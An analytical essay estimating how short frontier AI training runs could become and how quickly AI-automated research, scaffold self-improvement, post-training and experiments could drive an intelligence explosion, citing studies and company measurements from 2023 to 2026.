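Both studies used optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights) from the Adam family, still the most common in language model training. Newer optimizers seem to work with much larger batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, compares AdamW with two optimizers that treat each table of weights as a whole. With Muon, one of the two, a model with 72 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens did better with batches of 50 million tokens than it did with AdamW and batches of 25 million.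 A model with 30 billion weights trained acceptably on 3 trillion tokens with batches of 75 million, or about 40,000 steps. Other tests used batches of up to 100 million tokens.

Quality slipped in places. On one test of knowledge and reasoning, the 30-billion-weight model scored 58.2 with Muon and the smallest batches and 55.6 with the largest, though AdamW scored only 54.5 with the smallest. The models also pass each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Each subnetwork therefore processes only a small part of the batch, which probably makes large batches easier to use. The largest training run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 7,000 times less than the 100-day example run in the first section.

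The critical batch size therefore depends partly on the training method. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that batches of 2 million tokens, about twice the critical size given by the formula above, did almost no harm in a run of 10.4 billion tokens. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) found that SOAP, the other optimizer in NVIDIA's comparison, was the best of five with batches of up to 1 million tokens but third best at 2 million.

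In another experiment, making batches 16 times larger partway through a run worsened the model's predictions. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the damage over the next stretch of training. If so few directions cause so much of the damage, better optimizers might raise the limit on batch size further. The experiment doesn't show how to get this benefit quickly, because the small-batch updates still have to happen in sequence.

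### Data movement and latency

Developers can also shorten each step by splitting the model across chips. They can put different layers on different chips, divide a single matrix multiplication among many chips, or, if the model has subnetworks, put those on separate chips. All three methods require the chips to exchange intermediate results.

As the computation is split into smaller pieces, moving data takes up more of the time. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d^3 operations but moves only about 3d^2 numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that NVIDIA's H100 chip has to wait for its own memory if the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. Links between chips are slower than that memory.

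Even a tiny multiplication takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds on an older NVIDIA chip, and they allow 9 microseconds to include communication. A model with 100 layers, each needing two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, therefore needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. At that speed, the 600,000 steps of the earlier example would take 36 minutes. As a run is shortened, data movement becomes a problem long before latency does.

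Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the best way to divide a run among any number of chips. They found that a three-month run on H100s becomes inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. They also found that latency makes such a run impossible above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

According to their simplified equations, both limits grow with the square of the run's length. A run half as long gives the chips half the time, and it also has to get through its steps faster, which lowers the number of chips it can use. Applying this to their three-month figures gives:

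| Length of run | Limit for efficient training | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 30 days | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 10 days | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 3 days | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 1 day | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |

By these figures, a developer could cut the 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP example run from 100 days to about 12 without losing much efficiency, but would need more than eight times as many chips.

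On a fixed cluster, the compute available to a run is proportional to its length, but the most it can use efficiently is proportional to the square of its length. Runs below a certain length therefore can't use all the chips efficiently. That length is about a day and a half for the 100,000-chip cluster in the first section. It is more than a year for the cluster assumed in Forethought's spreadsheet, which is nearly 300 times as fast and could perform 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, so even that cluster's first run would be inefficient.

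These lengths are very uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their simplified limits could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and on a fixed cluster an error in the limit changes the length of the shortest efficient run by the same factor. They assume a model that uses all its weights for every token and is trained on 20 tokens per weight. They also assume that chips never fail, which is optimistic, but that the cluster uses H100s with ordinary links between machines. Cutting latency tenfold and connecting the whole cluster with NVIDIA's fastest links would raise the efficient limit to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, although they say this may be unrealistically optimistic.

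Batch size matters even more. The limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and the simplified equations use batches of 4 million tokens. When Epoch AI let batches grow according to the formula from Zhang and colleagues, the efficient limit for a three-month run rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Under the same formula, the shortest efficient run on Forethought's cluster falls from over a year to roughly nine days, a figure that accounts for shorter runs needing smaller batches.

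In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted whether more elaborate optimizers would ever be practical for frontier runs, but thought they could greatly increase critical batch sizes if they did prove practical. NVIDIA's results are some evidence that they are, at least at moderate scale. Muon and SOAP make it harder to divide the work among chips because they need each table of weights in one piece. Khona and colleagues had to design a new way of spreading layers over chips so that most of the extra communication happens while the chips are doing other work.

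None of these efficiency limits is absolute. A developer in a hurry could let chips sit idle, or lend the spare ones to AI researchers for experiments.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the program can score each prediction immediately. In reinforcement learning, scoring has to wait until the model finishes its attempt at a task. If each attempt takes six hours and the weights change only after a round of attempts, there can be four updates a day, so a hundred updates would take 25 days.

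More chips allow more attempts per round but don't make any one attempt finish sooner, because a model writes its output in sequence and may also have to wait for a program to run. Better hardware for running models could let the model write faster, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the time spent waiting for programs.

Developers can start new attempts before the slowest ones have finished. This keeps the chips busy and allows more frequent updates, but some attempts come from an older version of the model. It still takes six hours to learn whether a change in the model's behaviour improves the outcome of a six-hour task. Developers could also reward partial progress, or train on shorter tasks and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones.

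The delay may well grow as AI takes over research. Training a model to design good experiments could require it to run them, and some would be small training runs. For illustration, if each attempt takes two days, even 20 rounds take 40 days. A delay that long could make reinforcement learning the longest part of a run once pretraining has become quick.

### New chips arrive late

AI could also help to produce more and better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops by what AI improves, and estimates for each how likely progress is to accelerate once AI has fully automated the work:

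| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a new model, about three months | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | adapting factories and printing new chips, many months | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | building new factories, years | 80% | 10^5 using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls the probabilities and growth figures very rough. The order of the delays is much more reliable. A new chip design can often go straight to an existing factory, while a better chipmaking machine must first be built and installed.

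If the first run takes 100 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, all the later runs together take less than 100 days. A chip that AI began designing at the start would probably not have left the factory by then. Even if AI designed the chip instantly, manufacturing would take months, and the chips would then need a building with enough power and cooling.

Clusters keep growing in the meantime because companies have already ordered chips. At the past rate of about 2.4 times a year, three months of growth would shorten a 100-day run to 80 days. Three years of growth would shorten it to about a week, if the run could use that many chips. Hardware growth therefore matters far more to a takeoff that lasts years than to one that lasts months.

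A developer can get chips faster by taking them from other work. If a run uses a quarter of a company's chips, using all of them could make it up to four times as fast. This speedup is available only once, and it would leave no chips for customers and researchers. Epoch AI also mentions spreading a run over several clusters.

The hardware delays might shrink as well. Forethought describes a scenario in which a large software explosion, lasting months, improves technology so much that chips and factories can also be made quickly. It notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, in days, but concedes that general-purpose chips might take longer to make than fly brains. Faster hardware production could keep AI progress going after software reaches its limits, but it would come too late to shorten the runs that produced the software explosion. In another Forethought scenario,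 software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for hardware.

### A range for the floor

The shortest useful run at the frontier would plausibly take three days to a month, most likely one to two weeks. This assumes that efficiency gains have already reduced the computation enough for the available chips to finish in that time. The range includes the ten-day floor used as an example earlier and is far shorter than the roughly nine months that would be economically optimal at today's pace of progress.

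The lower end adds a day or two of reinforcement learning on short tasks to the day and a half at which a 100,000-chip cluster starts to lose efficiency. The middle comes from the nine days for Forethought's much larger cluster. The upper end allows for about a hundred rounds of six-hour attempts, and possibly for critical batch sizes that stop growing.

Researchers have measured the latency of single operations and tested batches of up to 100 million tokens on models far smaller than frontier models. Estimates of how many days a frontier run would take are extrapolated from those measurements. The estimate for reinforcement learning is the least reliable, because it depends on how long each attempt lasts and how many rounds of training the model needs. Training research agents on two-day experiments could easily take more than a month, however fast pretraining became.

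## How much can improve without a full new training run

The length of a training run limits takeoff speed only if large improvements require a new run. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it a little further, changing the software around it, or making it cheaper to run. Davidson's estimates of the delay from retraining leave out these gains. If they are large and continue, takeoff could be much faster than in his spreadsheet.

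### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic estimate of these gains. They asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without the improvement, and called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
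2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would produce the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They used published results, which often gave only a lower bound. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second copy, trained to check answers, picked the best. This beat a version with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. Some of their other estimates were:

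| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | above 20 for facts and maths, none for translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | about 9 on some tests | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | above 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
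| An agent that searches through possible programs | above 10 in coding | none | 80 times |
| Continued training on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, above 67 in maths | 10% | unchanged |
| Learning from a stronger model's answers | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Learning from its own checked solutions | above 22 in coding | 0.04% | unchanged |

Most of the gains they found were above 5, and the one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training compute.

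These numbers probably overstate the improvements. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, and most of the methods help with only a few kinds of task. The ratio also becomes enormous if extra training compute barely helps on a test. One extrapolation in the paper gives a 1.2-million-fold gain, which its authors don't believe. When they recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was much smaller.

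We also can't multiply the gains together. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns from combining several improvements, but had too little data to measure them. One of their examples is consistent with this: six successive changes to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, raised the share of problems that a small version solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, and two of the changes produced nearly all of the increase.

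### Continued training, old weights and distillation

In continued pretraining, developers keep the existing weights and train the model on more text. For Minerva, Google continued training its PaLM model on scientific papers, using 1,024 chips for 29 days. The extra training would have taken about five days on the 6,144 chips used for PaLM's original run. Minerva was much better than PaLM at maths, but it had the same architecture.

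Developers can sometimes also change part of the architecture and keep the old weights. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, researchers gave finished models a mechanism for looking up similar passages in a database. This added less than 10% to the number of weights and took less than 3.3% of the original training compute. The compute-equivalent gain was 8 to 17 on one collection of text and 43 on another, but there was almost no gain on two others. The method works because most of the old network stays in place, so the old weights would be of little use in a thoroughly different architecture.

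Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on another model's answers. Microsoft's Orca, with 13 billion weights, learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks. The training took 200 hours on 20 chips. Distillation can quickly give a developer many AI researchers that need little compute to run, but it can't improve the best existing model, because it needs a better model as the teacher.

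A model can partly escape this limit by teaching itself, if a program can check the answers. In the last row of the table, models wrote coding puzzles, attempted them, and trained on the solutions that worked. Checking made a large difference in a related test, where a small model trained on a larger model's solutions. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 7.5% to 38.2% when a program had removed the wrong solutions, but only to 21.5% when they were left in. Much of AI research can't be checked this quickly.

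### Reinforcement learning on the same base model

The most important recent gain of this kind came from training models to reason at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely base. It used a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much compute would have matched o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, matching o1 would have taken about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. The reasoning training probably increased compute by less than 20%.

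About half of that gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. The two gains multiply, so each is roughly threefold. Longer thinking also uses more of a fixed cluster's compute, since it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch also had to guess which models shared a base, and about a tenth of the tests showed almost no improvement. Still, a general gain of around tenfold is impressive for so little training. OpenAI evidently found the approach worthwhile. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

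Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how far such training can go. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly on maths problems with a model of 8 billion weights. Scores on problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A the ceiling, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and B the steepness of the curve. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. If B is 1, twice that compute gives two thirds of the possible gain, four times gives 80%, and ten times gives 91%. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours closely predicted the second half.

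The ceiling depends on both the training method and the model. In one study, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. AI researchers could look for more such changes in experiments that take days. But a better base model also helps a lot. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, a larger model in the same study matched or beat the smaller one while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

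*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the ceiling on scores beyond the reach of most training budgets. Below that ceiling, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points, so progress on a fixed cluster slows, with each equal gain taking twice as long as the one before.

Improvement also depends on the base model, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. A model that solves a problem 3.5% of the time has a 43% chance of producing at least one success to reward in 16 attempts, but at 0.3% the chance is only 5%. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights that started at 3.5% improved after a delay, while one with 1.5 billion weights that started at 0.3% largely failed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving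 significantly on the base model can require exponentially many attempts when the reward depends only on the final answer.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) looked at problems that base models rarely solved and found that independent training runs tended to improve on the same ones. This suggests that the base model largely determines which problems it can learn to solve. Some of the improvement was rather trivial, because one base model had often failed to give a final answer.

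Reinforcement learning can be quick. For R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that ratio, reinforcement learning after a 100-day pretraining run would take less than four days on the same cluster. But OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and at ten times DeepSeek's ratio, reinforcement learning after the same run would take over a month.

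Long tasks are a bigger problem. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues made 7,400 updates to the weights. If each round took six hours, as in the earlier example, and produced one update, that many updates would take five years. Making eight updates per round, which matches the lag that worked best in their tests, would cut this to just under eight months. Reinforcement learning on research tasks may therefore be no faster than a full run.

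### Scaffolds and faster inference

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and organises its attempts at a task. Both developers and AI agents can change a scaffold without changing the model's weights.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The agent examines records of its performance on coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. Any archived version can produce further versions, so a change that lowers the score at first may still lead to a better version later.

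The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, with the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet frozen. The experiment took about two weeks with two rounds running at a time, so each round lasted about eight hours. Ord's estimate that redesigning a scaffold takes seconds may be right for writing the new code, but testing it takes far longer.

Gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents seem to have been better at improving themselves. But their discoveries included finer editing tools and choosing the best of several attempts, and Davidson and colleagues had already suggested that the second might be a one-time gain. The final agent was about as good as the best openly available human-designed agent for SWE-bench, and well ahead of a human-designed agent on another test.

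The new scaffold also worked with other models, but its value varied:

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

Moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 made no difference with the old scaffold but added almost ten points with the new one. Scaffold improvements can therefore carry over to the next model and become more valuable there.

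*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports better results than earlier self-improving agents, with less computing time spent on the search. Its method evolved a scaffold using GPT-5 mini. When run with GPT-5, that scaffold matched the best officially checked results from human-designed agents on a related test.

Neither system retrained its model. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code, but left this out because training is expensive. Better pretraining code would help only after someone used it in a new run.

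Faster inference is the most immediate improvement. One method, quantization, stores weights with fewer digits so that the same chips can do more work. Faster inference provides more AI labour, but it doesn't let a model do tasks it would fail at however many times it tried. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, running ten times as many copies would double the pace of software progress, while making each copy think ten times as fast would roughly triple it.

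Some scaffolds instead reduce the number of copies of a model that a cluster can run. If a scaffold needs 80 times as much computing per task, a cluster that could run 400,000 copies can run the equivalent of 5,000.

### Whether short loops could carry a takeoff

Forethought thinks improvements made without a full new training run could allow a very fast takeoff. Better prompts, tools and quantization help AI researchers immediately, and the researchers can then look for more improvements. On this view, progress can continue while the next model trains.

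In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, however, Ord takes the view that repeated scaffold redesigns soon stop helping if the model stays the same. This is a judgement about how much of an AI's research ability lies outside the model, and he offers no measurement. If he is right, each base model has a maximum capability, so even infinitely many short redesign loops couldn't produce a singularity.

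The gain available without a full new training run can be large even if it is limited. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a tenfold gain equals about a year of progress. But if each new base model is four times better than the last and post-training always adds a factor of ten, the finished models still improve only fourfold per generation. Short post-training loops would then make every model better without speeding up improvement from one generation to the next, unless the better models also shorten the research. Today's models already include the gain from reasoning training, so another tenfold gain would have to come from something new.

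A decisive experiment would freeze one base model and let its agents improve everything else for months on a fixed cluster, then test them on research tasks they hadn't practised. If the proportional gains stayed steady or grew, short loops could sustain a takeoff. If they shrank and recovered only with a new base model, Ord would be right. No one seems to have published such an experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, but it ran for only two weeks on coding tests, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The reinforcement learning results show that a single method has a ceiling on a given model, but not that new methods would run out.

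OpenAI's releases suggest that models can keep improving for many months without a full new training run. The company went almost 14 months between fully retrained base models and kept releasing better models in the meantime, although it's unclear how much continued pretraining contributed. If AI made the same improvements ten times as fast, they would last about six weeks. A frontier run might eventually take only one or two weeks, so these improvements could sustain progress until the next base model was ready. If runs took 100 days, the improvements would run out less than halfway through.

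## Research between runs: AI labour, human labour and experiments

Research takes at least three quarters of a frontier generation, according to Forethought's 2025 figures. AI could greatly shorten the research phase, because once a run finishes, the chips that trained the new model can run many copies of it.

### How many researchers a finished run provides

Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, because the program has to predict the token and then calculate how to change the weights. Running a finished model needs only the prediction, which takes about two operations. If a cluster were equally efficient at both, it could write tokens three times as fast as it processed them in training. The number of copies it can run is therefore

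copies = 3uD / (Ts)

Here D is the number of training tokens, T is the run's length in seconds, and s is the number of tokens each copy generates per second. The factor u accounts for chips being less efficient at generating text than at training.

The 100,000-chip cluster in the first section performs 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 1.7 trillion weights on 34 trillion tokens. If each copy of the model writes ten words (about 13 tokens) a second, and the chips are a quarter as efficient as in training, the cluster can run about 230,000 copies. This is in line with the "hundreds of thousands" that Eth and Davidson estimated. This labour becomes available all at once because the chips are used for training until the run ends.

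The cluster used for a larger training run can also run more copies of the trained model. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives the example of a developer who trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, using 100 times as much compute in a run of the same length. The developer's cluster can then run ten times as many copies of the new model as the earlier cluster could run of the old one.

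The number of copies is a poor measure of how much research they could do. Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. If it needed a thousand seconds, 230,000 copies would do the work of 230 experts working nonstop, or nearly 1,000 working 40 hours a week. The supply of AI labour could therefore be modest at first, although it would grow as AI became cheaper to run.

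The next training run also needs chips. If the developer gives it half of this cluster, 115,000 copies remain and the run takes twice as long. Companies also have other chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments. Experiments would compete with AI researchers for chips.

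### Harder ideas and duplicated work

More researchers find improvements faster, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson imagine one AI researcher who writes a paper a month and needs two papers to double the efficiency of AI software. The first doubling therefore takes two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows.

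The returns to research, r, summarise this contest. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives r = 1.07. His efficiency figure combines four estimates. The main one measures the rate of decline in the compute needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on a science test.

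Epoch's researchers, including Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, have estimated r in several fields. For image recognition, they compared gains in training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field. These estimates appear below with Tadepalli's and with one for language models by Ho and Parker Whitfill, which he also cites:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
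| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The number of researchers is also a poor measure of effort, since newcomers to a fast-growing field may be less productive on average than the people already there.

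Eth and Davidson start from figures like these and adjust them. They think r could be up to twice as high once better post-training and faster inference are included, and perhaps twice as high again with new capabilities, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because the past gains came while researchers' supply of chips was growing. These adjustments are their own judgements, and they change r by as much as the choice of field does. The evidence on r is therefore compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown.

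Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work, and copies of one model are especially likely to have the same ideas. The forum post assumes that 100 times as many copies produce only ten times as much research. At that rate, a company that went from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to 100,000 would finish nine months of research in about 27 days, if nothing else held it up.

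### Whether labour can replace experiments

Experiments are the most obvious thing that could hold it up. AI researchers might propose thousands of changes to a training method in a day, but the company still needs chips to test them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. A common formula for research output, R, is

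R = (0.5K^p + 0.5L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments and L is labour, both equal to 1 at the start, and the two have equal weight. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) If compute stays fixed while labour grows, research output rises by these factors:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
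| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed, but that ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.8, it is 16 times the starting output. At σ = 0.5, it is twice the starting output, but it would be ten times if compute had a weight of 0.1. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent endless acceleration while still allowing research to become ten times faster.

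*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. In the simplest version of the paper's model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

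That version gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A software intelligence explosion is therefore possible under the first version and practically ruled out under the second.

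Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from above the critical value of 1 to 0.89. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for other work as for final training runs.

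The two figures may define training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if it stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. This is especially a risk for the second estimate, because assuming a fixed ratio also means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Even perfect data of this kind would only show how companies substituted between people and chips at past prices, which is little guide to what happens when the supply of labour suddenly grows a hundredfold.

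Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the argument that compute will be a bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. With abundant labour, a company could check every experiment for mistakes before starting it, watch it continuously and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Researchers could also concentrate on scaffolds and brief fine-tuning, which need less compute to test.

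Making experiments more efficient doesn't help if their size has to keep up with the largest models, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, an efficiency gain then makes both grow in step. Whether this happens depends on how the developer uses the gain. If all of it goes into capability, each training run uses as much physical compute as before, and the chips can run the same number of near-frontier experiments. If each run instead takes half as long as the last on a fixed cluster, it uses half the physical compute, and the same chips can run twice as many experiments at any given fraction of the run's size. Shortening runs would therefore speed up research as well as training, but would give up some capability.

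This works less well if the best improvements appear only at large scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) allows that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which under most of the estimates above would turn acceleration into a slowdown. Eth and Davidson's replies make the compute bottleneck look less severe but don't remove this problem.

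### Shortages of data

Recent AI progress has also depended on rapid growth in training data, which can't continue indefinitely. Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion doesn't require this growth, because better software also reduces the amount of data a model needs. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. The quality and familiarity of the data are more serious problems than its quantity.

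AI companies now improve their training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate how they do their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and training its successor on the answer. This takes compute, and the supply of compute is fixed. Companies can already create some training tasks that teach more than human examples do, but Forethought expects improvement to be harder above the human level.

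The problem of familiarity arises because current models need many more examples than people do to learn something. They understand the transformer, the dominant network design, from millions of articles, discussions and programs that people have written about it. A design that AI has just invented would have at most a few papers describing it, so AI could become worse at research after inventing something new. To avoid this, it would have to write a large and varied set of examples or find a way to learn from fewer.

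Forethought expects both problems to lengthen each step of progress by about the same proportion. For example, steps of 80, 64 and 51 days might become steps of 120, 96 and 77 days. The total is 50% longer, but each step still takes 80% as long as the one before. The author would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by 25% with every step in this example, the steps would stop getting shorter. A constant handicap is plausible for unfamiliar designs, since no new design comes with a human library. A constant handicap is less obvious for data quality, because examples may become harder to create and check as AI moves further beyond what people can do.

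Forethought is less confident about the period before the explosion. There is plenty of data on writing code but much less on choosing which research to pursue, so a lack of data could significantly delay the first AI able to do all AI research. That would postpone takeoff but not necessarily slow it.

### Direction and review by people

Tadepalli calculates how far unlimited AI labour could raise research output while people still have to do some of the tasks. If people must do 5% of the work and other work can't substitute for it, the limit is 20 times what the human researchers would produce alone. With his central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another (σ = 0.61), the limit is about 2,200 times.

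Review is probably closer to the first case, because a company can't replace a safety check by writing more code. If human work takes 5% of a nine-month research stage and never shrinks, each generation needs at least 13 days of human work, which is as long as the shortest frontier training runs are likely to be. The time people spend could also grow, because AI produces more work for them to check.

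A company can shorten this stage by checking less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit that contribution. The paper also mentions a proposal by Lifland and others for a mandatory delay before developers may use a new model for AI research. Such a delay would set a minimum generation time, however fast training and research became.

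### What AI companies measured in 2026

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that tests of AI capability may not reflect how much AI research is really automated. They recommend tracking what happens inside companies, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the budget goes on computing instead of staff. Companies have begun to publish some figures, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

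| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Anthropic | 26% in August |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude | Anthropic | about 4 times |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported | METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | about 8 times as many as in 2024 |
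| How often AI made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic | 64% in April, up from 50% for 2025 models |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models | OpenAI | up 100-fold in six months |

Tadepalli explains that Anthropic measured automation by sorting its research and development into 378 kinds of task. It weighted each kind by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published neither the individual ratings nor the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

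Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is consistent with the 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half the time the work takes. Claude also helps with the tasks it doesn't lead, but those gains may be small, or the company may be waiting for experiments.

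In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An AI that gets stuck overnight has to wait until someone arrives in the morning, so it may save much less time than the amount of work it does would suggest.

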